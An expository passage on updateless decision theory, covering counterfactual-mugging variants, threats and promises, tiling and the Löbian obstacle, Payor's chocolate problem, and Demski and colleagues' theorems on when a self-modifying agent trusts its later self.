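| 9 flips, all heads | 10/11 | $0.00 | Either |
| 10 flips, all heads | 11/12 | −$0.83 | Refuse |

The agent needs to see ten heads in a row before it refuses. If one of the flips was tails, it needs to see at least 21 flips.

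In Version B, Omega pays the $100 on tails with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, averaged over all the demonstration flips it might have seen. Take any one sequence of flips, and let w be its probability given that the official flip lands heads. If the agent is willing to pay after that sequence, it loses $10 in a fraction w of the heads histories. In every tails history, its chance of receiving the $100 goes up by w, whatever flips it saw there. Before any demonstration, heads and tails are equally likely on the official flip, because the possible biases average out to a fair coin. Willingness to pay after the sequence therefore adds

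0.5 × 100w − 0.5 × 10w = 45w

dollars to the value of the policy. This is positive for every sequence that could occur, so the agent pays regardless of the flips it has seen. It would also always pay at these stakes if Omega weighted each sequence by its probability before the official flip.

For an agent that has just seen ten heads out of ten, w is 1/6, so by the prior its willingness to pay is worth 45 × 1/6 = $7.50. If the agent updated on the ten heads before deciding, it would give tails a probability of only 1/12. It would then expect its willingness to pay to bring in 1/12 × 1/6 × 100 = $1.39 and to cost 11/12 × 10 = $9.17, so it would refuse. It would be neglecting the histories in which the demonstration went differently and the official flip landed tails, which provide most of the reward for paying.

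Demski and colleagues conclude that UDT 1.1 acts as if it had updated on a piece of information exactly when Omega takes that information as given in its reasoning about the agent. In Version A, Omega takes the demonstration flips as given when it asks what the agent would have done, so the agent should too. In Version B, Omega averages over them, so the agent should disregard what they show about the coin. Omega does not take the official flip as given in either version, because on tails it asks what the agent would have done on heads.

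An agent might have seen ten heads out of ten without knowing which version Omega is playing. Judged by the prior, a policy of paying after that sequence is worth $7.50 in Version B. In Version A, paying loses an average of $0.83 when the sequence occurs, and the sequence has a prior probability of 1/11, so the policy is worth about −$0.076. If the prior gives Version B a probability v, the agent should pay when 7.5v > 0.076(1 − v), or when v is above 1%. So if two UDT agents have seen the same flips, but one began with v at 2% and the other with v at 0.5%, only the first should pay.

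Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, points out that an agent that lets its later actions depend on later information can respond well in some situations, but others may be able to exploit it. Soto argues that no rule can settle how much dependence to allow independently of the agent's beliefs, so agents with different priors will settle it differently. The choice of prior therefore matters, and theorists disagree about which one an agent should use.

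### Promises, threats and resolutions

A UDT agent honours the commitments that are part of the best policy according to its prior. These aren't always the commitments it has announced.

Alice's threat to hunt Bob down if he steals from her is an example. Suppose a theft would cost her $20 and carrying out the threat would cost her another $100 in effort and risk. If her policy is to let thefts go, Bob will steal with probability 0.5, and she loses $10 on average. If her policy is to follow through, and this lowers the probability of theft to 0.05, she loses 0.05 × $120 = $6 on average. Following through is the better policy, so if Bob does steal, UDT has her go after him. But if following through lowers the probability only to 0.2, she loses $24 on average under that policy and should let the theft go. The two policies are equally good when the probability of theft under following through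 is 1/12.

Whether Alice spoke the threat aloud matters only if it changes what Bob is likely to do. If he is hard to deter, she drops the matter even though she threatened him. If he is easy to deter and can tell what sort of person she is, she follows through even if she never said a word. The theft may suggest that Bob is hard to deter, but she decides using the probabilities she had before it.

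Game theorists would usually say that Alice should let the theft go in either case. Suppose her willingness to follow through stops Bob from stealing. Then her policy of punishing theft and his policy of not stealing form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither could do better by changing policy alone. According to the wiki entry, standard game theory still rejects this equilibrium because it isn't subgame perfect. Subgame perfection requires each player's policy to be the best one in every situation that could arise, including those the equilibrium prevents. Alice's policy fails this requirement because once Bob has stolen, carrying out the threat only leaves her worse off. An agent using UDT drops the requirement and evaluates the policy as a whole.

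Demski and colleagues mention mutually assured destruction, in which each side deters an attack by promising to retaliate. An agent that follows CDT or EDT can't make this promise credible if retaliating would leave it worse off. UDT makes retaliation possible without a binding device, but it doesn't make it right in every case. An agent whose prior gave deterrence a substantial chance of failing might expect to lose more by retaliating than it would gain by preventing attacks.

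UDT treats promises the same way. The hitchhiker pays a driver who rescued him because she predicted he would pay, even if neither of them mentioned money. Suppose instead that the driver picks up everyone she finds in the desert, and he promises her $1,000 on the way to town. She would have rescued him whether or not he was going to pay, so UDT gives him no reason to keep the promise. He might have other reasons, such as his reputation or a dislike of breaking his word, but these would count equally under CDT or EDT.

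A resolution made by mistake does not bind the agent either. Suppose that before the demonstration flips in Version A, the agent resolved to pay Omega whatever it saw. It then sees ten heads out of ten, and the official flip also lands heads. The best policy by its prior was always to refuse after those flips, so it refuses. An agent with what Meacham calls resolve would stick to its plan and pay. The updateless agent would also pay if it had signed the contract with the $50 penalty instead of merely making a resolution, because refusing would then cost it $50.

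## What does it mean for a decision theory to tile?

An agent that rewrites its own code, like one that builds a new machine to carry on its work, decides what kind of agent will make the later choices. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, therefore treated self-modification as a special case of building a successor. They studied "tiling" agents, which approve building agents very like themselves and with similar goals, so that the pattern can repeat. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Tiling agents theory*, likens the successors to repeating tiles on a tessellated plane.

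A decision theory can be one of the properties that repeat from an agent to its successors. UDT tiles if an agent that follows it never has a motive to become, or to build, an agent that follows a different decision theory. Whether UDT tiles depends on what the agent can change and on its other properties.

### Trust between decision points

Demski and colleagues make the idea more precise by dividing an agent into "agent-moments". An agent-moment is an agent at the point when it makes a single decision, and an agent-over-time is a collection of agent-moments that share one identity. One agent-moment (the trustor) trusts another (the trustee) if, given the chance to modify the trustee, it does not prefer to. A set of properties tiles if earlier agent-moments trust later ones, relative to a stated set of modifications, some of which could remove those properties.

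In Parfit's hitchhiker, the trustor might be the traveller in the desert and the trustee the same man later, in town. If the traveller follows CDT and the driver has not yet read his face, he wants to bind his later self to pay, which means he does not trust that self. If he follows UDT, he trusts his later self.

A trustor can trust its later self in this sense and still expect it to make mistakes. It leaves its later self alone because every available modification would make things worse. Whether it trusts its later self can therefore change when a new modification becomes available.

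Demski and colleagues describe a game that shows this. An agent presses a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second try, and asks it to press again. It gets $10 if it pressed green both times, $5 if red both times, and otherwise nothing. The agent knows these payouts throughout. A UDT 1.0 agent can get stuck here, as it did when it had to ask for $10 or $20. If at each press it is 90% sure that the other press is red, whatever it does now, it expects $4.50 from pressing red and $1 from pressing green. It therefore presses red both times and gets $5 rather than $10.

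Now suppose that before the game someone offers to alter the agent for free. The agent expects to press red on the first try, so with a device that forced only the second press to be green it would get $1, which is less than it expects without the device. With a device that forced both presses to be green it would get $10, so it would accept. The agent therefore trusts its later self relative to changes in one press, but not relative to changes in both.

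Demski and colleagues define trust as the absence of a preference for modification. Requiring a preference against modification would be unreasonable, because many rewrites make no difference. Replacing code with different code that behaves identically doesn't change expected utility, just as a free contract to pay Omega doesn't change it for an agent that was going to pay anyway. The usual tiling theorem is therefore that the agent does not strictly prefer any self-modification.

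A tie between rewriting and staying the same can matter, however. Suppose a rewrite would change the agent's behaviour only in situations to which its prior gives zero probability. The rewrite does not change expected utility, so the agent might accept it and, in those situations, lose a property that someone wanted it to keep. A theorem that the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself does not rule this out.

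It is also unusual for a property to tile by itself. For example, the designers of a trading program that never lies to customers may be able to show that it will build an honest successor, but their argument will probably rely on something else about the program, such as its skill at predicting what its successors will do. If the successor is honest but predicts badly, it may build a third program that lies. The argument covers the second step only if the successor inherits the skill along with the honesty. So Demski and colleagues think that researchers will usually need to investigate whether a whole abstract description of an agent tiles. The description can omit details such as the hardware, provided the hardware runs the software faithfully.

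### Tiling and consistency

Demski and colleagues call two older notions precursors of tiling. An agent is dynamically consistent if it carries out the plan it earlier judged best. A decision theory is reflectively consistent if it does not recommend replacing itself with another. The two notions are easy to confuse because CDT and EDT fail both in counterfactual mugging. Demski (2024), in *Seeking Collaborators*, uses "reflective consistency" as another name for the tiling problem.

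In the button game, UDT 1.0 is dynamically consistent when each response is considered separately, but it is not reflectively consistent. An agent that follows it never changes its mind about a press because it uses the same prior throughout. It ranks red above green for the second press before the game begins, and it still does when the second press arrives. However, UDT 1.0 recommends a rewrite that would make the agent press green twice. The agent could get this result by rewriting itself to follow UDT 1.1.

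After that rewrite, the agent would still want money and still choose by its prior. The game gives it no motive to change either of these, but does give it a motive to stop choosing one response at a time. UDT 1.0 as a whole is either reflectively consistent or not, but we can ask which of its parts tile.

The agent can fairly be called dynamically inconsistent if dynamic consistency applies to whole plans, because pressing green twice was the better plan from the start. But UDT 1.0 does not compare whole plans when it chooses, and the agent never reverses a ranking as an updateful agent does.

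### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff began with agents that perform an act only if they can formally prove that it meets some standard, such as achieving the agent's goal. I will call such an act "safe" for short. In the most straightforward formalization, they found that an agent of this kind could not approve a successor that used the same proof system as the agent. They named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem of the logician Martin Löb.

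Let T be a proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", and let □φ be the sentence, in T's own language, that T proves φ. Löb's theorem is then:

If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

In words, T can prove "if φ has a proof in T, then φ is true" only when T can already prove φ. This is surprising because anyone who relies on T presumably believes that whatever it proves is true. One would expect T to prove this too, at least for harmless-looking sentences.

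The reason it cannot is closely related to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove φ, and therefore that adding "φ is false" to T creates no contradiction. It has then proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "φ is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* covers Gödel's theorem and Löb's in the same chapter.

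Now suppose that an agent acts only on proofs in T and is considering a successor that does the same. The agent tries to prove that everything the successor does will be safe:

1. The agent knows how the successor works. For any act b, the successor performs b only if T proves that b is safe. In symbols, does(b) → □safe(b).
2. The agent needs to show that if the successor performs b, then b is safe. In symbols, does(b) → safe(b).
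3. If it cannot tell in advance which acts the successor will perform, it has to bridge the gap with □safe(b) → safe(b), for every possible b.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves □safe(b) → safe(b) only for acts that T can already prove safe.
5. Some possible acts are not safe. If T proves only truths, it does not prove that these acts are safe, so the agent cannot complete step 3 and does not approve the successor.

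An outside observer who believes that T proves only truths can conclude that the successor is safe. The agent itself reasons in T, as its successor does, so it cannot prove that the successor is safe, even if the successor is an exact copy of itself.

One way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker system. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true. An agent using T₁ can approve a successor that uses T, but not one that uses T₁. Adding the same kind of assumption about T₁ gives T₂, and so on. An agent that starts with T₅ can approve a successor with T₄, which can approve one with T₃, but the fifth successor has only T. This design is poorly suited to a machine that is supposed to improve itself, because each agent is logically weaker than the one before it.

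Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used more technical methods to show that agents could avoid the obstacle, but they considered the underlying puzzles only partly solved. The problem remains even though real machines have limited memory and speed. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends Löb's theorem to systems with bounded resources for writing and checking proofs.

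### Payor's chocolate problem

Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, describes a simple case in which a small change of definition lets a proof-based agent approve itself. Someone asks a computer program either whether it would like some chocolate or, given another program's source code, whether it accepts that program as its successor. The designer wants the program to take the chocolate and to accept a broad range of successors, but every chain of successors must keep taking chocolate.

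Call a program good if every program in every chain of accepted successors that starts with it takes the chocolate. Equivalently, a good program takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. Payor first considers a program, Bot, that takes the chocolate and accepts a successor Y exactly when T proves that Y is good:

Bot accepts Y ⇔ □good(Y)

To accept a copy of itself, Bot would need a proof of good(Bot). Since Bot takes the chocolate, this comes down to a proof that it accepts only good successors:

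for every Y, □good(Y) → good(Y)

Let Y be a program that refuses chocolate. T can prove that good(Y) is false, so if T could prove the line above, it could also prove that it never proves good(Y). By Löb's theorem, T would then prove good(Y). If T is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, it cannot prove good(Y). It therefore cannot prove the line above, and Bot turns down its own copy.

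Payor then changes what the program has to prove. Under the new definition, a program is good′ if it takes the chocolate and if T proves, of every successor it accepts, that the successor is good′:

good′(X) ⇔ X takes the chocolate, and for every Y, if X accepts Y then □good′(Y)

The definition refers to itself, but only inside the □, as a statement about what T can prove, and logicians have standard ways to construct such sentences. The revised program, Bot′, takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when □good′(Y). To accept itself, it needs a proof of the following:

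for every Y, □good′(Y) → □good′(Y)

The two sides are identical, so T proves this immediately and Bot′ accepts its copy. Bot′ only has to prove that whenever a successor appears, there will be a proof at that time of the successor's goodness′. It no longer has to prove in advance that all the later proofs will be correct.

Bot′ also accepts Bot and every successor that Bot would have accepted. Löb's theorem makes all solutions to the circular definition provably equivalent. A commenter had worried that the definition might have many different solutions, so that a program using one would distrust a program using another, but withdrew the objection because of this equivalence.

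With this change, good′ guarantees the chocolate only if T is sound. Suppose Bot′ accepts Y, which means T has proved that Y is good′. If T is sound, then Y is good′, so Y takes the chocolate and T has proved that each successor Y accepts is good′. An observer who trusts T can repeat this argument along the whole chain, but Bot′ cannot, so the problem of getting an agent to trust its own proof system remains.

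The problem comes back when the successor works a little differently. Payor considers a program that accepts Y if T proves that a proof of good′(Y) exists. To approve this program, Bot′ would have to show that □□good′(Y) implies □good′(Y), and Löb's theorem blocks this step, as before, for a Y that refuses chocolate. Yet anyone who trusts T would see the program as a reasonable successor. Payor calls the approach brittle and notes that someone posting as Giles had suggested it thirteen years earlier.

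### Reasoning by probability

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing, in April 2013, that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This suggested that a tiling result for probabilistic agents might be simpler than the logical ones, though Armstrong did not prove that any probabilistic agent tiles.

Certainty matters because Löb's theorem applies when T proves □φ → φ. An agent that is 99.9% confident in □φ → φ has not proved it, so Löb's theorem does not force it to accept φ. The agent can be nearly sure that its successor's proofs are correct and still doubt statements that nobody has proved.

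An agent that maximises expected utility also has less to establish. It only needs to show that no available modification has a higher expected utility, not that every act of its successor will be safe. Suppose an agent will choose between two shares next week, one of which will pay $100 and the other nothing. It expects to have read both companies' accounts by then, which would give it a 90% chance of picking the right share. If it fixed the choice today, it would have to guess, and its expected payoff would be $50. Leaving the choice to its later self has an expected payoff of $90, so it does that despite the 10% chance of a mistake.

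Small chances of failure add up over many generations. If each successor is 99% likely to preserve some property, the chance that it survives a hundred generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A commenter on Payor's post suggested requiring the chance of failure to shrink fast enough with each generation. If it is 0.5% for the first successor and halves with each generation after that, the total never exceeds 1%, so the property has at least a 99% chance of surviving an endless chain.

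But a probabilistic agent must first be able to reason about itself. Logicians have well-developed tools for sentences that refer to their own provability, and Demski recalls that probability theory had nothing similar when this research began. In 2013 Paul Christiano and others showed how a system could assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, welcomed the result but cautioned that it did not resolve the Löbian obstacle. To consider the obstacle resolved, he wanted a version that a computer could run and a demonstration of a self-modifying agent using it.

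Demski wrote in 2024 that he had "lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling". He thought probabilistic results could be strong enough, with less suspicious-looking solutions, and that expected utility was a better way to understand agents anyway. He would rather prove that a system as a whole has some safety property than have the system prove a separate safety claim about each action. He still expected Löb-style reasoning to matter for cooperation between agents.

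Payor is less willing to give up on logic. He thinks researchers should be able to get whatever works with probabilities to work with proofs too, once they find some missing pieces. He also asks why anyone should trust a probability distribution to be sensible about the particular questions on which safety depends. This is a serious difficulty for the probabilistic approach. The agent in the share example trusts its later self because it assigns a 90% probability to that self choosing correctly, so if that figure is badly wrong, its trust is misplaced. But the proof-based agent depends on T in a similar way, so I don't think the objection favours logic as clearly as Payor suggests.

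### The Vingean principle

An agent could avoid most of these difficulties if it could work out exactly what its successor would do. In the argument from Löb's theorem, it could list the acts the successor would perform and prove each one safe, so it would not need □safe(b) → safe(b) for every possible act b. But an agent that can do this has already done the successor's thinking, so it has little reason to build a successor that thinks better or has more information.

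Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore proposed what Demski and colleagues call the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, which says that a tiling result should allow for a trustor that cannot predict what the trustee will do. The trustor must then rely on more abstract knowledge, such as what the trustee wants and how it chooses. People do this when they play a strong chess program. They expect to lose without knowing which moves will beat them, and if they could predict the moves, they would be as good at chess as the program. The agent with the two shares meets the same condition, since it trusts its later self's choice without knowing which share its later self will choose.

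Some results about probabilistic agents do not meet this standard. Demski describes work on "reflective oracles", hypothetical devices that let a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. An agent with such a device can represent itself and its successors without contradiction, but it trusts them by foreseeing what they will do. Demski notes that our universe does not seem to allow such computation, and that it is easy to trust someone whose every action one can foresee.

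Without foresight, an agent can acquire a new motive to modify itself. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* (2018) illustrates this with a "hamster dance". Suppose an agent would gain by performing the dance but does not know the moves, and some other policy would perform them correctly. The agent can compare acts such as moving its left arm, but it may value none of them as much as making whatever move the other policy would make. If it could compute that move, it could copy it and go on choosing for itself. Since it can't, it may prefer to turn itself into the other policy, even though nobody is rewarding it for how it thinks. A tiling theorem that respects the Vingean principle needs an assumption that excludes cases like this one.

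## Can it be proved that updateless decision theory tiles?

In August 2024, Demski wrote in *In defense of open-minded UDT* that he knew of no tiling theorem for UDT, so nobody knew whether the theory was reflectively consistent. A commenter replied that it probably wasn't. The following March, Demski and colleagues published several theorems in *Understanding Trust*, which he had drafted in 2024, according to his *Understanding Trust Project Update*. Under each theorem's assumptions, a UDT agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues call the results mathematical sketches. The proofs are short, and how much they establish depends mostly on whether the assumptions are reasonable.

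### Self-modifying actions and their imitations

To compare an agent that rewrites itself with one that doesn't, Demski and colleagues call some of the agent's actions self-modifying. Such an action fixes the agent's response to one or more other observations. If the agent later makes one of those observations, it gives the fixed response, whatever it would otherwise have done.

Each self-modifying action has an imitation that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, if a robot can modify its circuits with a soldering iron, it can also pretend to do so.

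One can use imitations to convert a self-modifying policy into an "effective policy", which produces the same outward behaviour without any self-modification. One replaces a self-modifying action with its imitation, writes in the responses that the action would have forced, and repeats this until no self-modifying actions are left.

Suppose that before the flip in counterfactual mugging, the agent can install a device in itself that forces it to pay Omega when asked. It can also pretend to install the device. The agent has four policies:

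| Before the flip | Response the policy assigns to Omega's request | What the agent does when asked | Value before the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install | Pay | Pays | $45 |
| Install | Refuse | Pays | $45 |
| Pretend | Pay | Pays | $45 |
| Pretend | Refuse | Refuses | $0 |

The first three policies have the same effective policy, which is to pretend and then pay.

An effective policy isn't always well defined. Suppose an agent's policy for Monday is to fix its Tuesday response as B, and its policy for Tuesday is to fix its Monday response as C. If we replace the Monday action first, the agent pretends on Monday and does B on Tuesday. If we replace the Tuesday action first, it does C on Monday and pretends on Tuesday. Demski and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the available actions always lead to a single effective policy. In practice, this means an agent can't change what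 it has already done, although their mathematics doesn't include time.

The model also leaves out modifications that can fail and modifications that depend on the agent's current policy. In a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, Demski instead gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. He considers this an incremental improvement, and in *Coherent Care* (February 2026) he was still trying to settle on an achievable next theorem.

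### A theorem for UDT 1.1

The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs only one assumption, which Demski and colleagues call Policy Fairness. It requires that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Writing eff(π) for the effective policy of π:

If eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then Eₚ(u | π∗ = π₁) = Eₚ(u | π∗ = π₂)

Theorem 1 is that under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy. The proof has four steps:

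1. Let πₘ be any policy that includes a self-modifying action.
2. Its effective policy, eff(πₘ), includes no self-modifying actions, so there is nothing left in it to replace. Therefore eff(eff(πₘ)) = eff(πₘ).
3. This means that πₘ and eff(πₘ) have the same effective policy, so by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility.
4. For every self-modifying policy there is therefore a policy without self-modification that is exactly as good, so no self-modifying policy can be strictly better than all the others.

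In the table, installing the device and planning to refuse is worth $45, and so is pretending to install it and then paying. The reasoning resembles the earlier argument that the agent gained nothing from a contract because it could choose the same behaviour without one.

Demski and colleagues don't find this theorem very satisfying. A tiling theorem should explain why an agent can trust its future self to make a later choice. But UDT 1.1 fixes every response in a single calculation, so there is no separate later choice. The agent could repeat the calculation each time it has to act, but it would still do no significant reasoning about other versions of itself.

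A powerful agent couldn't choose this way in any case, because there are far too many policies to compare. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* (Diffractor, 2024) gives the example of an agent that makes one of two possible observations at each of ten steps and always has two available actions. It may have to act after any of 1,023 different histories, so it has 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits. No shortcut is safe in general, because for any policy the agent skips, one can imagine a world that rewards it only for following that exact policy in every conceivable circumstance. Real agents therefore have to do some of their thinking when a situation arises.

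### The red and green buttons

UDT 1.0 picks one response at a time, so it does leave later choices until later. This makes it a better test of trust, but it can also fail to coordinate its choices, as it did in the button game. That game pays $10 for pressing green on both tries, $5 for pressing red on both and nothing otherwise.

Let g be the agent's probability that its other press is green, and suppose it thinks this doesn't depend on what it presses now. Pressing green is then worth 10g dollars and pressing red is worth 5(1 − g) dollars, so green is better only if g is above 1/3. The agent that was 90% sure its other press was red had a g of 0.1, so it pressed red both times. Its belief was accurate, but it earned $5 less than it would have by pressing green both times.

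Diffractor compares an agent's choices in different situations to the moves of separate players who all want the same thing. In the button game, pressing green twice and pressing red twice are both Nash equilibria, although both players would prefer the first. A UDT 1.0 agent changes only one response at a time, so it can get stuck in the worse equilibrium.

The agent would press green if it took each press as strong evidence about the other. If it thinks the two presses will match with probability s, whichever button it presses now, then green is worth 10s dollars and red is worth 5s dollars. Dai had originally assumed that correlations like this would lead UDT 1.0 to the best overall policy, but when he introduced UDT 1.1, he explained that he had found an apparent counterexample.

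In the button game, the agent knows which try it is on, so it has two different observations and could respond differently to each. Demski and colleagues note that if the two tries looked identical to the agent, UDT 1.0 would press green every time. A single response would then determine both presses, and the agent would just compare $10 with $5.

A small change to the game gives the agent a reason to modify itself. Suppose the first try also offers a blue button, which counts as green and forces the agent to press green on the second try. An agent that is 90% sure it will otherwise press red on the second try values blue at $10 and red at $4.50. A button that counted as green but didn't force anything would be worth only $1. The payouts depend only on which buttons the agent presses, so the game satisfies Policy Fairness, yet UDT 1.0 strictly prefers to modify itself. A tiling theorem for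 UDT 1.0 therefore needs an assumption beyond Policy Fairness.

### Assuming that the agent coordinates

Demski and colleagues first add an assumption they call Policy Coordination. It says that if some policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, then each of that policy's responses, considered separately, is also at least as good as the agent's actual response.

In the original button game, an agent that presses red twice doesn't satisfy this. Pressing green twice is worth $10 rather than $5, but the agent values a single green press at $1 and a single red press at $4.50.

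Theorem 2 combines this assumption with Policy Fairness and concludes that a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof starts by supposing the opposite:

1. Suppose that on observing o, the agent strictly prefers some self-modifying action to every action that isn't self-modifying. Its actual policy π∗ then has it modify itself at o.
2. By Policy Fairness, eff(π∗) is exactly as good as π∗.
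3. By Policy Coordination, what eff(π∗) has the agent do at o must be at least as good as what π∗ has it do there.
4. But eff(π∗) has it do something that isn't self-modifying, which contradicts the first step.

Policy Coordination comes close to assuming the conclusion. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent installs the device in counterfactual mugging. Its effective policy is to pretend and then pay, which is also worth $45. Policy Coordination therefore requires that pretending, considered separately, be worth at least as much as installing, which is what we wanted to show.

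Demski and colleagues make this criticism themselves. They describe the agent's belief that its own decisions are good as a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They wanted the agent to trust its later self because of what it knows about how that self decides.

### Trusting a choice one cannot predict

Theorem 3 has the same conclusion as Theorem 2, but its assumptions require the agent to reason about its own decision procedure. The agent may know a description of its later response without knowing which response fits it. For example, a UDT 1.0 agent might be certain that it will give whichever response its rule ranks highest, but not yet have worked out which one that is.

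The theorem uses five assumptions. Several concern the "best pair", which is the action now and the response to some other observation that together have the highest expected utility. The action now must not be self-modifying.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A self-modifying action forces exactly one response, to a different observation, and the forced response isn't itself self-modifying. |
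| Fine-Grained Fairness | A self-modifying action is worth exactly as much as its imitation would be if the agent gave the forced response anyway. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | If the agent supposes only that its other response will be the one in the best pair, whichever that is, it expects to do at least as well as the best pair would. |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the response it ranks highest when it considers that response separately is also the one in the best pair. |
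| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it gives whichever response UDT 1.0 ranks highest. |

Let m be a self-modifying action that the agent could take when it observes o. Let f be the imitation of m, and let r be the response that m forces at another observation, o′. The letter a stands for any action at o that isn't self-modifying, and s for any response at o′. The proof compares m with the best of the actions a through a chain of expected utilities:

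1. Eₚ(u | m) = Eₚ(u | f and r), by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. This is at most the maximum over a of Eₚ(u | a and r), because f is one of the actions that a stands for.
3. This is at most the maximum over a and s of Eₚ(u | a and s), because r is one of the responses that s stands for. The a and s that reach this maximum are the best pair.
4. This is at most the maximum over a of Eₚ(u | a, and my response at o′ is the one in the best pair), by Faith in Joint Argmax.
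5. This equals the maximum over a of Eₚ(u | a, and my response at o′ is the one I rank highest separately), by Action Coordination.
6. This equals the maximum over a of Eₚ(u | a), by Knowledge of Decision Procedure. The agent is already certain that it will give the response it ranks highest, so supposing this changes nothing.

The first value in the chain is the value of the agent modifying itself, and the last is the value of the best action that leaves it unmodified. The agent therefore does not strictly prefer the modification.

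Action Coordination excludes the game with the blue button. If the agent is 90% sure that its first press won't be green, it ranks red highest for the second press, but the best pair of presses is green both times, so Step 5 fails. The proof would still work for an agent that expected to press green first, because green would then be best for the second press both on its own and as part of the pair.

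An appendix to *Understanding Trust* gives an earlier version of the theorem with a stronger conclusion, that a self-modifying action is never better than its imitation. This version also needs a stronger assumption, that learning one of its responses never changes which of its other responses the agent thinks is best. The button game violates this assumption even for an agent that expects to press green, because if the agent learned that its other press was red, it would want to press red too. Demski and colleagues judged the later version an improvement.

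### Installing a forced payment

Counterfactual mugging shows what the agent has to believe about itself for the chain to hold. Before the flip, installing the device is worth $45, because the agent will certainly pay if asked. If it only pretends, it may pay or refuse. Let q be its credence that it would refuse. With probability 1 − q it has a policy worth $45, and with probability q it has a policy worth nothing, so pretending is worth

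(1 − q) × 45 + q × 0 = 45(1 − q)

dollars. Installing the device is better by 45q dollars. At a q of 1%, the agent would pay up to $0.45 for the device. It has no reason to prefer the device only if q is zero.

An agent that would always pay might still install the device, because its decision depends on its own estimate of q. In the earlier example, the person's doubts about himself were justified, because he did have a 10% chance of losing his nerve.

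The first three links of the chain don't depend on q. Installing the device is worth $45, the same as pretending and then paying, and no other pair of choices is worth more. The last three links require pretending to be worth at least $45 too, which is possible only if q is zero. Each of these three links rules out a different reason for the agent to doubt that it will pay.

Knowledge of Decision Procedure means the agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 when Omega asks. Without this certainty, it might worry that it will panic, or that a fault in its program will make it update on heads and refuse. If it assigns a 5% probability to such a failure, the device is worth $2.25 to it.

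Action Coordination ensures that UDT 1.0's highest-ranked response fits the agent's best overall plan. This condition holds in this game because paying is worth $45 and refusing is worth less, unless the agent is already sure that it will install the device. But in the button game, an agent could be certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 and still expect to do badly.

Faith in Joint Argmax addresses the case where the agent knows it will give the best response but isn't sure which one that is. Suppose the rules of Omega's game are so complicated that the agent is only 98% confident it will conclude that it should pay. Pretending is then worth 0.98 × 45 = $44.10, so the agent would pay up to $0.90 for the device, even though it never doubts that it will follow UDT 1.0.

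### The weakest assumption

Demski and colleagues consider Faith in Joint Argmax rather strong. The agent has to either know or overestimate how good its chosen response will be, though it doesn't have to know which response it will choose. They compare this to a chess player who knows how good her next move will be before she knows what the move is.

Suppose an agent will later choose between two moves, which it currently values at $60 and $50. It is 80% sure that its rule will select the $60 move. If it treats the other 20% as a chance of making the worse choice, it values leaving the decision to the rule at

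0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = $58

This is less than $60, so the assumption fails, and a device that forced the $60 move would be worth $2.

The agent might instead think that its rule would select the other move only if that move turned out to be worth $80. It would then value leaving the decision to the rule at 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 80 = $64, and the assumption would hold. So the agent has to know that its rule looks for the best move, and also expect the rule to make a surprising choice only when there is a good reason for it.

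Demski and colleagues say that Theorem 3 respects the Vingean principle, since the agent needn't foresee its later acts, but they admit that Faith in Joint Argmax almost violates it. In counterfactual mugging, paying is the only response worth $45, so an agent certain of getting a policy worth $45 is also certain that it will pay. If Omega accepted either cash or a cheque, the agent could be certain of the $45 without knowing which it would hand over. The theorem therefore allows the agent to be uncertain about its later choice, but not about how good that choice will be.

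Suppose this assumption fails slightly, so that leaving the later response to the agent's rule is worth up to ε less than the best pair, while the other assumptions hold exactly. The same chain then shows that no self-modification is better than the best alternative by more than ε. The essay *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* proves this and tries to show that the gap shrinks as the agent learns. In the example with the complicated rules, ε is $0.90, so the agent would leave itself alone if the device cost $1.

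Limited Self-Modification also restricts Theorem 3 to modifications that change a single response. An agent that replaced its decision theory would probably change its responses to many observations at once, so the theorem doesn't rule out rewriting a UDT agent into a CDT agent. It also doesn't cover a device that forces both presses in the button game. Theorems 1 and 2 allow larger rewrites, but they have the weaknesses already described.

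Demski and colleagues call the restrictions on self-modification "obviously severe" but expect that researchers can relax them significantly. They think some limits will remain for agents that learn from experience. An agent never reaches a point at which it has seen all the consequences of a permanent change to itself, so it can't learn from experience whether such changes are good.

### When the world is not fair

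All these theorems depend on some form of fairness, and Demski and colleagues think that any tiling theorem will need it, because otherwise the world could punish agents for staying as they are. They consider it fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it could walk in another direction, but unfair to punish it for being written in C++ rather than Python, or for the details of how it thinks.

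No decision theory tiles in a world that punishes agents merely for using it. Suppose Omega inspects every agent's code at noon and fines the agent $100 if the code contains UDT. An agent that follows UDT could write its chosen policy into a table, delete the rest of its decision procedure before noon, and consult the table from then on. It would behave exactly as before but avoid the fine, so it strictly prefers the rewrite. Omega could fine agents that use CDT, EDT or any other theory in the same way.

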